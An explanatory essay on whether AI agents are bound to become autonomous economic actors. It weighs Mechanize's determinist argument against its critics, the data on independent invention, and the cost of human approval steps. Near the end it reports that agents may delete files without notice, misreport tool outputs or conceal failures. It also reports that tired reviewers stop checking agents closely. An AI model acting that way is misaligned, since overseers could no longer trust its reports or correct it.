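# Is the arrival of AI agents as active participants inevitable? Market pressure and deliberate choice in the path of a technology

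## What is said to be inevitable

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions itself, such as running code, buying goods or negotiating a price. Most current agents are large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, connected to web browsers, payment systems and other software. Many technologists and economists believe that agents will inevitably spread through the economy, whatever any person, firm or government now chooses, because those who decline to use agents will lose business to those who do. Scholars of technology tend to distrust such claims and point to technologies whose development depended on early accidents, laws and decisions.

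Much of the disagreement comes from two loosely defined words. "Agent" can mean anything from a shopping assistant to a replacement for a whole department, and "inevitable" is applied to several predictions, some of which could be true even if others are false.

### Tools, agents and participants

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found that even the leading developers emphasize different things. OpenAI stresses the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own process and its use of tools. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) listed four properties that a system can have to varying degrees, without drawing a single dividing line: complex goals, a complex environment, independent planning, and direct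 action. Direct action is the property that matters for the inevitability dispute. A system without it is a Tool AI, which only gives information or advice that a person then acts on.

A furniture maker that needs ten thousand steel hinges could use a Tool AI or an agent. The Tool AI reads catalogues and delivery records and recommends a supplier, and the purchasing manager telephones, haggles, signs and pays. If she ignores the recommendation, nothing is ordered. The agent writes to forty suppliers, uses their competing quotes to negotiate a price, places the order and pays the invoice. Both may use the same language model. Toner and colleagues describe how agents are usually built, with "scaffolding" software that turns the model's text into commands for a browser or another program and feeds the results back to the model.

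Such a system can take part in economic life to different degrees. At the low end, it advises and the manager makes every decision. Many executives would allow only this when the stakes are high. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* reports survey figures showing that 52% of chief financial officers would let autonomous AI recommend changes to cash holdings or payment timing, but fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets.

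A system that acts with approval goes further by preparing the hinge order, which the manager approves before any money moves. The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* describes a similar live pilot. The buying company approves an invoice, and the agent then enters the supplier's payment portal, proves its identity and pays by card, under controls tied to that approval.

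The next step is to give the agent discretion. The manager sets a budget and a deadline, and the agent decides whom to buy from and what to pay without coming back to her. An agent that transacts, negotiates or decides on someone's behalf without approval of each step is an active participant. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme, counts a system as an autonomous agent only if it can act in this way. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic interviewed 69 of its employees about what they would sell and buy, gave each person's agent $100, and let the agents bargain with one another without asking their humans for approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale, and the resulting supplier contracts are binding,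 according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

In the most extreme case, the agent holds resources or legal standing of its own. It might have a balance to spend, or it might own the goods it buys, sign contracts as a party and face a lawsuit if a payment fails. Some agents have already been given money to spend. Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026) covered an event in Abu Dhabi where each agent had its own digital wallet, filled with a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency. The agents bought coffee and merchandise and paid one another for services, spending just over $1,000 in total. The event was a demonstration hosted by a company that runs a marketplace for agents, and no agent received legal rights there. Toner and colleagues list legal personhood among the questions that existing law may struggle with,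 and Anthropic's researchers write that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist.

The fullest account by economists of what active participants would do is *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. It builds on Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the costs of using a market shape how people organise firms. These costs come from learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Agents can potentially do all of this at very low marginal cost. They can also bargain differently from people. A human negotiator wants to finish because her time is scarce, but an agent is limited by computing power, so it can open talks months early and keep many going at once. The researchers, one of whom works for Amazon,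 expect agents to catch on first where people already pay intermediaries, as in real estate and recruitment.

Shahidi and colleagues also distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which carries the user's instructions from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform supplies and may use to steer customers towards its own interests. They warn that adoption can be sensible for each user and bad for the market as a whole. For instance, AI-written job applications take so little effort that they can overwhelm employers and make the right candidate harder to find. In their account economic forces govern the outcome, yet they conclude that the effects depend critically on collective choices about agent design, market structure and regulation. In an earlier draft, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) sketched a sequence for adoption in which agents first help with separate tasks while decision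 rights stay where they were, and firms rebuild whole processes around them only later.

### The argument from Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take a much bolder position in their October essay, *The future of AI is already written*. They call the apparent choice between agents that automate entire jobs and tools that assist human workers a false one. The three run Mechanize, a company working towards the full automation of the economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

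They argue first that people do not choose the order in which they discover technologies. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. As evidence that the order is more or less fixed, they cite independent inventors, who often reach the same result at about the same time, and civilisations without contact, which converged on the same basic techniques.

The essay next claims that societies cannot refuse a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. It argues that governments could restrain nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job for nearly the same money, but that nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. The essay grants that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but discounts it because cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries,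 to give anyone a competitive edge.

The last step concerns AI itself. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues extend this reasoning to virtually every job. They accept that AI will assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, but expect AI that fully replaces them to win out eventually. On this view, humanity's only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for someone else to bring it about. They also argue that full automation would be good, which is a separate claim from its being inevitable.

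The case for agents over tools depends almost entirely on the example of the cleaning robots, which claims that a human in the process is a bottleneck that competitors will remove. The other steps give little support. A fixed order of discovery concerns what people invent and leaves open what they do with it. The warning that a nation without AI will fall far behind concerns refusing AI altogether. A country that equips every worker with excellent tools has not refused AI, so the warning gives it no reason to prefer agents.

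In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply, Drago objects that the essay narrows its thesis. It begins with the claim that nearly all technologies appear once their prerequisites exist, and ends with the claim that only those that give a decisive advantage do. He also finds the argument circular, because if a society declines a technology, a defender can always answer that its advantage must not have been decisive. This objection holds unless someone can measure the advantage before knowing whether people adopted the technology, and the essay offers no way to do so.

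Drago also questions Mechanize's motives. He writes that the company is recruiting, and that people who truly believed the outcome was inevitable would have no need to work for it. This objection only partly works, since Barnett and colleagues say openly that effort can speed things up. Drago has a stake as well, having co-founded Workshop Labs, and he urges talented people to build AI that augments workers. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* raises the suspicion more generally, noting that people who claim to know where technology is heading are rewarded with lecture fees and book contracts. Such interests are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

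### Five claims in one word

When people call AI agents inevitable, they may mean any of these:

1. Developers can build AI agents.
2. Someone will deploy them.
3. Nearly everyone must adopt them.
4. Agents will take one particular form, as full substitutes for human workers with wide authority.
5. Nobody will be able to reverse the result.

By December 2026, the claims that AI agents would be built and deployed had already come true. This outcome was less obvious in May 2024, when participants at the workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent products that, by the end of 2025, could pursue high-level goals, choose their own tools and change things in the world beyond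 the chat window. That count excludes agents for internal company use and agents that serve a single specialised field. Agents also handle binding supplier contracts and live invoice payments. The remaining dispute is about whether adoption will be universal, what form agents will take and whether their spread can be reversed.

Whether adoption becomes universal depends on whether companies must use agents to compete. The furniture maker has to use a purchasing agent only if its rivals' agents save them so much that it would otherwise lose customers. That depends on how large the saving is, how much of the final price it affects, and whether buyers care about anything besides price. Walmart's use of agents doesn't show that other companies must follow, and neither does widespread interest (in a mid-2025 McKinsey survey cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations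 were at least experimenting with agents). Toner and colleagues expected market forces to ensure the development of agents, but only to the extent that people can use them productively, which is a much weaker claim than that companies will be forced to use them.

On form, the most useful work is Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They grade autonomy by the role left to the user:

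- an operator directs the work and calls on the agent when needed;
- a collaborator shares the planning and the tasks;
- a consultant gives preferences while the agent leads;
- an approver steps in only to clear obstacles or sign off consequential actions;
- an observer can watch, and has an emergency off-switch.

They then sketch how one imaginary agent would work at every level of autonomy, keeping the model, tools and request the same. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision and that a more capable agent need not be more autonomous.

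Designers of products already on the market have made different choices about when an agent needs approval. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent asks for the user's approval at checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent Comet carries on by itself once it has its instructions. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval by default but lets automatically triggered agents run without it. These choices don't show that a cautious design can survive against a less cautious rival, and Barnett and colleagues would reply that it won't, at least not for long. An agent could also replace workers without having unlimited authority, for example by taking over an entire purchasing department while still facing a spending limit on every order.

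A further claim is that the adoption of agents is irreversible. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down to a valley floor, which barriers can slow but not stop. Keller replies in *Water Above the Ocean*, another response to Mechanize, that much of the world's water sits in lakes and glaciers, some of it frozen for a million years. Firms might all adopt agents and later drop them, for example after a run of frauds, provided they still had staff who could do the work. Toner and colleagues list fading skills and growing dependence among the risks of widespread use, and both would make agents harder to drop with each year.

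The Mechanize essay concedes that barriers can delay an outcome, and it discounts human cloning as a counterexample because cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. Drago calls this position unfalsifiable, since a prediction with no date is compatible with any amount of delay. Delay can matter a great deal even to someone who accepts that the outcome is inevitable. Keller draws a comparison with the British Empire, from which Canada, Australia, India and the United States all became independent, but by different routes, and the partition of India displaced millions of people. A slower arrival of powerful AI would give societies time to prepare, but it would also do harm, which Keller illustrates with the lives that would be lost if self-driving cars were delayed.

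### Strong and weak determinism

Technological determinism is the family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and largely shapes society. In *Acting Upon Us*, Tudge and Schmitt (2026) define its strong form, the idea that technology alone shapes society and, by extension, history, and report that scholars of science and technology have conclusively rejected it. Those scholars speak instead of social shaping or social construction, meaning that people with particular interests and institutions make technologies what they are. Public debate, by contrast, tends toward determinism. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* states that virtually every influential American who speaks about AI, including computer scientists, presents it as at some level out of control.

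In the weak form, technology is one powerful cause among several. It makes some outcomes much more likely and leaves others open. Keller, who accepts the label of technodeterminist, gives the example of rice. Growing it takes shared irrigation and an agreement about when to drain the fields, so rice-farming societies need more coordination than wheat-farming ones, where a family can manage alone. But the crop does not determine who governs. Keller similarly concludes that AI will put strong pressure on every society, and that the path each one takes will still make a difference.

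Barnett and colleagues conclude that roughly the same technologies would arrive in roughly the same order regardless of what anyone chooses. But of the two causes they name, physical constraints and economic incentives, only physical constraints lie wholly outside human control. What is profitable for a firm depends partly on taxes, wages, liability law and what customers will tolerate. A weak determinist can agree that cheap and capable agents would push every furniture maker in the same direction, but deny that this pressure determines how much authority the agents get. Strong determinism is harder to prove. It predicts that societies with the same prerequisites will arrive at the same technologies whatever their institutions, so well-documented exceptions count directly against it.

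## Whether technologies arrive in a fixed order

Barnett and colleagues argue that physics and economics fix the order in which technologies appear. Much of their evidence is that inventors working independently often produce the same thing. People drew determinist conclusions from such coincidences long before anyone worried about AI. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray. If Bell had fallen ill that winter, the argument goes, Gray would have the credit and everyone would still have telephones. The strength of this argument depends on how often inventors independently produce the same thing, and why.

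### Lists of duplicated inventions

The American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made the classic case for inevitability in their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They searched histories of science and technology and listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers observed sunspots in 1611, for example, and both Newton and Leibniz devised the calculus. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place, that nobody can know it in advance, and that it does not depend on any single inventor.

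This claim is conditional, and it depends heavily on what counts as a precondition. Ogburn included an urgent social need as well as tools and knowledge. He thought the invention of the steamboat was highly probable once boats and steam engines existed, but he was much less sure about the wheel, which he believed people had very probably invented only once.

Most of the list is also science rather than technology. Only 13 of the 148 entries are mechanical inventions such as the reaper and the sewing machine, and another 18 or so concern electricity. The rest are mainly theorems, physical laws and observations, where there is one right answer. Astronomers who point telescopes at the sun see the same spots, but engineers who want to move goods across a country can choose among several workable solutions.

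Robert Merton, another American sociologist, had collected 261 examples by 1961 and drew a bolder conclusion. In a passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. This has some merit, because a scientist who learns that a rival has published will often drop the problem, and historians will not count the discovery she would have made. But the proposal is very hard to refute, because a defender can cite any duplicated discovery as confirmation and explain any other by saying that someone else would have made it but gave up.

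In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2009) makes a more recent case for a fixed order, using three kinds of evidence: some trends in progress hold steady despite attempts to shift them, ancient peoples on separate continents developed technologies in similar sequences, and most inventions have more than one inventor. His example of a steady trend is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Moore's law is weak evidence about order because it describes the pace of a technology that companies had already decided to pursue, and chipmakers used it as a target. Kelly admits that convincing proof would require rerunning history and getting the same result.

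Kelly also claims less than Barnett and colleagues do. In his view the electric light bulb was inevitable (historians list 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison), but Edison's bulb, with its filament of carbonised bamboo, was not. He cites the secret nuclear programmes of the Second World War, in which six teams in four countries independently derived the formula for the critical mass that a chain reaction needs. The teams wrote the formula differently. Four largely ignored it as mere theory, two used it in experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. He concludes that the particulars often matter more to us than the part that was bound to happen. For AI agents, the particulars include whether the software must get approval before it spends someone's money.

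### How often inventors duplicate one another

In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy points out that lists of coinciding discoveries show that several people can have the same idea. They don't show how common this is, because the people who compiled them didn't also count the ideas that only one person had.

The same problem affects evidence that looks more rigorous. Kelly cites a study of patent disputes in which, 45% of the time, both sides could prove that they had a working model within six months of each other. But such disputes arise only when two parties claim the same invention, so the figure doesn't show how many inventions have a single inventor. Kelly regards scientists' own impressions as the strongest evidence, and cites a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom in which 46% of researchers believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice in their careers,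 and 16% three times or more. Clancy points out that in the same survey, only 1.2% of respondents said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through, the chance of losing the race on any given project was about 2.5%.

Other studies in Clancy's review support a similar figure. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared database before publication, so it holds a nearly complete record of the field. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used it to find that 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one independent discoverer. In evolutionary medicine, Painter and colleagues tracked 3,488 new technical terms that were used in later papers, and found that 197 of them (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this overstates the rate, because the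 same author may have written several of the papers, and puts the true figure nearer 2–3%.

Patents give even lower numbers. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to whoever invented first, and officials held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. There were 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014, against roughly 6.3 million successful applications, or about 0.02%. Clancy also estimated that at most about 8% of patented inventions are reinvented over the following decade. He puts little weight on this estimate. It leaves out inventors who searched the records and gave up, and it may include people who knowingly tried to patent a copy.

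Clancy then applies these rates to a discovery whose discoverer never lived. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54–67%. At these rates, nobody else would publish the findings of most ordinary papers within twenty years.

Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, obtained a very different result by looking only at major inventions. He took about 190 of them, dating from 1800 to 1970, from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched for rival inventors of each. He counted three kinds of duplication:

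- someone else described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, as Julius Lilienfeld did when he patented a transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs built one;
- someone else made a serious attempt along workable lines, as Wilhelm Ostwald did with ammonia before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded;
- someone else succeeded or nearly did, as with the jet engines of Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain.

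Potter found duplication of some kind for 105 of the inventions (55%), and rival successes or near-successes for 72 (38%). The overall rate hardly changed between 1800 and 1970 and varied little among mechanical, chemical, electrical and medical inventions. He tried to exclude copying. Thomas Hancock, for instance, worked out how to vulcanise rubber only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But the records are often unclear, and where historians described two efforts as independent, Potter generally accepted their judgement. Even so, his figures are well short of the patent scholar Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time.

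Importance probably explains most of the gap between 2% and 38%. In the protein data, the structures that looked most valuable in advance attracted far more teams, and the most popular cluster received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy calculates that if a rival has a 10% chance each year of finding an important idea, the chance that it stays unfound for twenty years drops to 12%. He thinks discoveries are most fragile when people recognise their importance only afterwards, because few are looking for them.

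The value of a capable AI agent was obvious in advance and many well-funded teams were trying to build one, so on Clancy's and Potter's evidence, the loss of any one inventor or company would probably not have prevented it. This supports the determinists' claim that someone would build agents, but it is much weaker support for the claim that the whole sequence of technologies is fixed.

### Why a high rate would not settle the matter

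Even if every important invention had three inventors, it would not follow that history would produce the same inventions if it ran again, because the three would not be independent trials. Potter explains his high rate by noting that inventors face the same well-known problems and draw on the same materials and techniques. Rival inventors who have read the same journals are neither fully independent nor copies of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate trials would be. It shows that one inventor could have been replaced if everything else had stayed the same, but the determinist has to prove that the same inventions would have appeared even if those other conditions had been different.

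A test of whether technologies arrive in a fixed order would ideally use groups of researchers who cannot read each other's work. Clancy describes two partial cases. During the First World War, scientific journals took more than a year to cross enemy lines, and the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Judging by the titles of their papers, scientists on the two sides worked on less similar topics each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for much longer. When it ended, Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet researchers had already done a great deal of work on such problems.

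This is evidence that the two sides diverged, but not that they would have ended up in different places. Clancy notes that the Soviet collapse had no obviously dramatic effect on the quality of mathematics, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important ideas. The wartime nuclear teams also converged despite their secrecy, but they had learned the same published physics before the war and were all pursuing the same goal.

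AI companies are much less isolated than any of these groups. They hire from one another, buy similar chips and build on the same research. Drago notes that Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, even though he says this was not the most profitable choice. If several companies then produced agents at about the same time, part of the explanation is that Google had published the design.

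In his book chapter *Convergence* (2010), Kelly finds further support in the work of the psychologist Dean Simonton. Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others to get 1,546 cases, and counted how many discoveries had two finders, three finders and so on. The proportions matched a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when many people each have a small chance of success. Kelly takes this to mean that who finds what is largely random, as one would expect if the discoveries themselves had to happen.

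But a Poisson distribution also predicts that some discoveries have no finder. If the average number of finders is μ, the share of discoveries with exactly k finders is μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!. If μ is one, 37% of the discoveries possible in the period have no finder, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. Among the discoveries that somebody makes, 42% have two or more finders, which is close to Potter's 38%. This toy calculation gives every discovery the same odds. It also ignores scientists who quit when a rival publishes, and accounting for them would reduce the number of misses. Still, many discoveries can be missed even when duplication is common, and historians' lists can't show how many because they include only inventions that somebody made.

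Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the inevitability of a discovery "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot tell how many people must work on it before a solution becomes likely. If each of twenty teams has an independent one-in-ten chance of solving a problem within a decade, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If governments and investors decide that so many teams are wasteful and pay for only two, the chance falls to 19%. Merton warned against this kind of saving because it could make a discovery "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

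Multiple invention is also weak evidence that technologies arrive in a fixed order. Two men independently built jet engines in the 1930s, which suggests that the jet engine was due, but not that it had to come before or after antibiotics. Some sequences are fixed because one invention is a component of another, and nobody disputes those. The more interesting claim is that even technologies that do not depend on each other arrive in a fixed order, and testing it requires comparing whole societies.

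### Wheels without carts

Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common after more than 10,000 years of separation, including irrigation, currency, professional armies and the number zero. Drago replies with the example of the wheel, which the peoples of Mesoamerica knew about and put on children's toys but never used for transport. Porters carried goods instead, even though the Maya had roads. Their raised limestone causeways were often ten to twelve feet wide, and one ran almost perfectly straight for over sixty miles.

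Determinists usually answer that Mesoamerica had no animals suitable for pulling a cart, so the wheel offered little advantage there and the prerequisites were not really in place. Drago makes a good objection, which is that people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts themselves. He adds that the Incas carried goods on the backs of llamas, which he thinks could have pulled carts. This example is weaker because llamas lived in the Andes, over a thousand miles from Mesoamerica, where the wheeled toys come from, so neither region clearly had both the idea of the wheel and an animal to pull a cart.

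Determinists can also argue that the Aztecs needed more time, since Mexico City has plenty of wheels today. Drago answers that the Spanish brought the carts, so this is diffusion rather than invention. After 1519 nobody could find out what the Aztecs would have done with another thousand years, so the case can't support either side's claims about the long run.

The wheel arguably supports the determinists on invention alone, since people on both sides of the Atlantic came up with it. But it counts against the further assumption that people will put a useful invention to its obvious use. Printing also shows that the same invention can have very different consequences depending on the society that has it. Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed much less in China than in Europe. A common explanation is that a script with thousands of characters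 made the type expensive to cast and sort.

Drago's other examples are inventions that disappeared. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a geared device that predicted the movements of the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. If a society can go backwards for that long, one technology does not always lead promptly to the next. A determinist can reply that both inventions, or something better, eventually came back, but without a time limit, no gap, however long, could disprove determinism.

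### A version that could fail

Drago's complaint that the thesis cannot be falsified is therefore fair. But a badly stated claim may still be true, and this one can be repaired. A testable version would have to:

1. describe the technology in general terms and list its prerequisites before anyone checks who invented it;
2. estimate its advantage over the best substitute in advance, for example as a saving in labour;
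3. set a deadline;
4. count only societies that could not learn from one another.

One such version might make two claims. First, if a technology would halve the labour in a common task, at least nine in ten isolated societies that have all its prerequisites will invent it within 500 years. Second, if two technologies do not depend on each other, any two isolated societies will invent them in the same order at least nine times out of ten. The thresholds are arbitrary, but evidence could contradict either claim.

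The second prediction fails for writing and metalworking. People in western Asia and Europe smelted copper well over a thousand years before anyone there could write. In Mesoamerica, writing came first, and metalworking followed perhaps a thousand years later. A looser claim fits the evidence better, since farming came before cities in both places. A proper test would need dozens of such pairs, chosen without knowing which technology came first, but writing and metalworking are enough to show that the order is not the same everywhere.

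No isolated societies remain in which to test the claim for modern technology, but we can still measure how quickly an invention follows once its prerequisites exist. The Mechanize essay, in a passage that Drago quotes, infers from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Two years is quick, but this is a single case, chosen after the event, and computing power was only one of the things required. A gap of decades is also possible, even after a discovery has been published. The biologist Gregor Mendel published his rules of heredity in 1866, and other scientists neglected them until three botanists rediscovered them in 1900.

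The technology also needed money, which Drago stresses did not come automatically. OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation with a billion-dollar pledge from donors who expected no return, and by his account most people there did not believe ChatGPT would succeed. He argues that such decisions brought general AI forward by decades. His evidence is that experts' forecasts have shortened about tenfold since 2020. This shows that progress surprised the experts, but not that these decisions caused it. If donors and managers can move a technology by even five years, they can still change what it arrives before and after. Drago's example is computer security, where he sees no reason in principle why tools for attack must come before tools for defence.

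## Why agents may outperform tools that wait for a human

Agents and Tool AI are both available now, so which one people choose to use matters more than which arrived first. Barnett and colleagues think agents are the obvious choice, because a human in the process is a bottleneck. Their example of cleaning robots illustrates this but doesn't measure how much a firm gains by removing the human. That gain depends on how long the human takes, how many mistakes she catches and what those mistakes would have cost.

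### The proposal for Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky (2012), who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. The research institute expected advanced AI to pursue goals and wanted to make those goals friendly to humans. Karnofsky objected that it had overlooked AI with no goals.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver follows it or asks for another. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of his critique with readers' replies, includes his comparison of tools and agents. Both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. The tool then summarises the result for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can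 separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky thought they could build a very capable AI and leave out the execution. People could then inspect its reasoning before anyone acted on it.

He anticipated the objection that a tool has to gather data, which is itself an action. He answered that the tool could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. Over time, people could stop reviewing the kinds of data collection that had proved reliable. This is sensible, but a tool could gradually become an agent as people stop reviewing more of its actions.

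Several readers replied that if execution is a separate step, anyone can add it. *Tools want to become agents* describes a subtler problem. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan wants it to make good use of every resource she controls, including the AI itself. The furniture maker's purchasing tool, for example, might correctly advise the manager to let it negotiate.

Karnofsky later became less confident in tools, though he still saw some potential in them. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he said that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He had also come to think it would be extremely hard to see how such systems reached their answers. That weakens his case that tools are safe, because a manager who can't follow the calculation can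 check only the recommendation.

### What an approval costs in time

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents would outcompete tools that wait for a human because they save the time and cost of human action, and because the ability to act makes them better at learning and reasoning.

The argument about time relies on Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to show how much a program gains from extra processors. If a share p of a task becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

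speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose it takes 54 minutes to find a supplier and prepare the paperwork for a purchase order, and 6 minutes for the manager to approve it. AI speeds up the first 54 of these 60 minutes, so p is 0.9.

| Speed of the AI's part | Total time with approval | Overall speedup | Approval's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 33 minutes | 1.8 | 18% |
| 10 times faster | 11.4 minutes | 5.3 | 53% |
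| 100 times faster | 6.5 minutes | 9.2 | 92% |
| 1,000 times faster | 6.1 minutes | 9.9 | 99% |

As long as a human has to approve the order, it can never go through more than ten times faster than before, however good the AI becomes. If the company drops the approval when the AI is 100 times faster, the order takes 32 seconds, which is 111 times faster than the original hour. Gwern argues that the gain from removing the human grows as the AI improves. Dropping the approval cuts less than a fifth of the total time with the slowest AI in the table and nearly all of it with the fastest.

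Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed. A trader that slow loses to faster ones. But if hinges take six weeks to arrive, saving six minutes on the order makes no noticeable difference.

For most companies the approver's wages matter more than the delay. One manager can approve ten orders an hour, no matter how many agents prepare them. If her time costs $60 an hour, each approval costs $6, and that cost doesn't fall as computing gets cheaper. If computing costs 50 cents per order, her approval would account for 92% of the combined cost.

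If she instead checks only the largest tenth of orders, at six minutes each, the average order takes 1.14 minutes, about 53 times faster than the original hour. The company gets nearly half of the possible speedup, and a human still decides the orders that matter most. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong argument against having a human approve every order, but a much weaker one for removing human approval entirely.

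Dropping approvals also leaves other delays in place. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI-assisted work, treating human judgement about unfamiliar problems as the part AI can't speed up. If the manager still has to decide what kind of hinge a new cabinet needs, the agent must wait for her before it starts. The paper notes a counterpoint, known as Gustafson's law, that people can use faster machines to do more routine work instead of finishing a fixed amount sooner.

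Agents delay one another as well. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adjusts Amdahl's law for the effort of coordinating N agents, using an efficiency E between zero and one:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − F) + F/(N · E))

F is the share of the work that the agents can divide among themselves. With five agents and F at 0.8, the ordinary law gives a speedup of 2.8. If coordination reduces E to 0.8, the speedup falls to 2.5. The paper attributes part of the loss to agents communicating in natural language, which is less precise than the codes ordinary programs exchange, and removing the human wouldn't recover that loss.

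### When a review pays for itself

A review takes time, but it can also prevent losses. It is worth having when

(error rate without review − error rate with review) × average loss per error > cost of the review

If a $10 review cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, it prevents 1.5 errors in every hundred orders. It breaks even when the average error costs $10 / 0.015, or about $667. Ordering the wrong hinges might cost the furniture maker $5,000 in returned cabinets, so reviewing a hinge order saves $75 on average. A $40 order for printer paper is not worth reviewing, because the review would save only 60 cents on average.

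More reliable agents weaken the case for review. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.2% and the reviewer still caught three-quarters of the errors, the average error would have to cost $6,667 before review paid for itself. But managers are likely to give a more reliable agent bigger decisions, which raises the loss when it goes wrong.

The average loss must include rare disasters. Suppose an ordinary error costs $100, but one error in 10,000 costs $10 million. The disasters add $1,000 to the average loss, so the $10 review is worthwhile after all, provided the reviewer catches disasters at the same rate as ordinary errors. A company that has never had a disaster could easily leave disasters out of the calculation. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost over $400 million in less than an hour in 2012. He argues that no high-frequency trader could stay profitable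 with many humans in the process, so people may struggle to find a problem and intervene before the losses mount.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is often unrealistic. Agents produce text and actions faster than people can read them, and users who face one approval request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. People who rely on automation for long enough can also lose the skills they would need to take over. The paper reviews earlier studies and reports no new measurements, so it doesn't show how many errors a typical reviewer misses. In the $10 example, a tired reviewer who caught half as many errors would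 reduce the error rate only to 1.25%, and the break-even loss would double to $1,333.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses in the software, staff rotation and training to recognise fatigue, rather than removing the reviewer. They point out that agents may delete files without notifying anyone, misreport what another program returned, or conceal a failure. An early mistake can also spoil the rest of the task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it completes a 50-step task without error only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 95%. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, but they have to detect them first.

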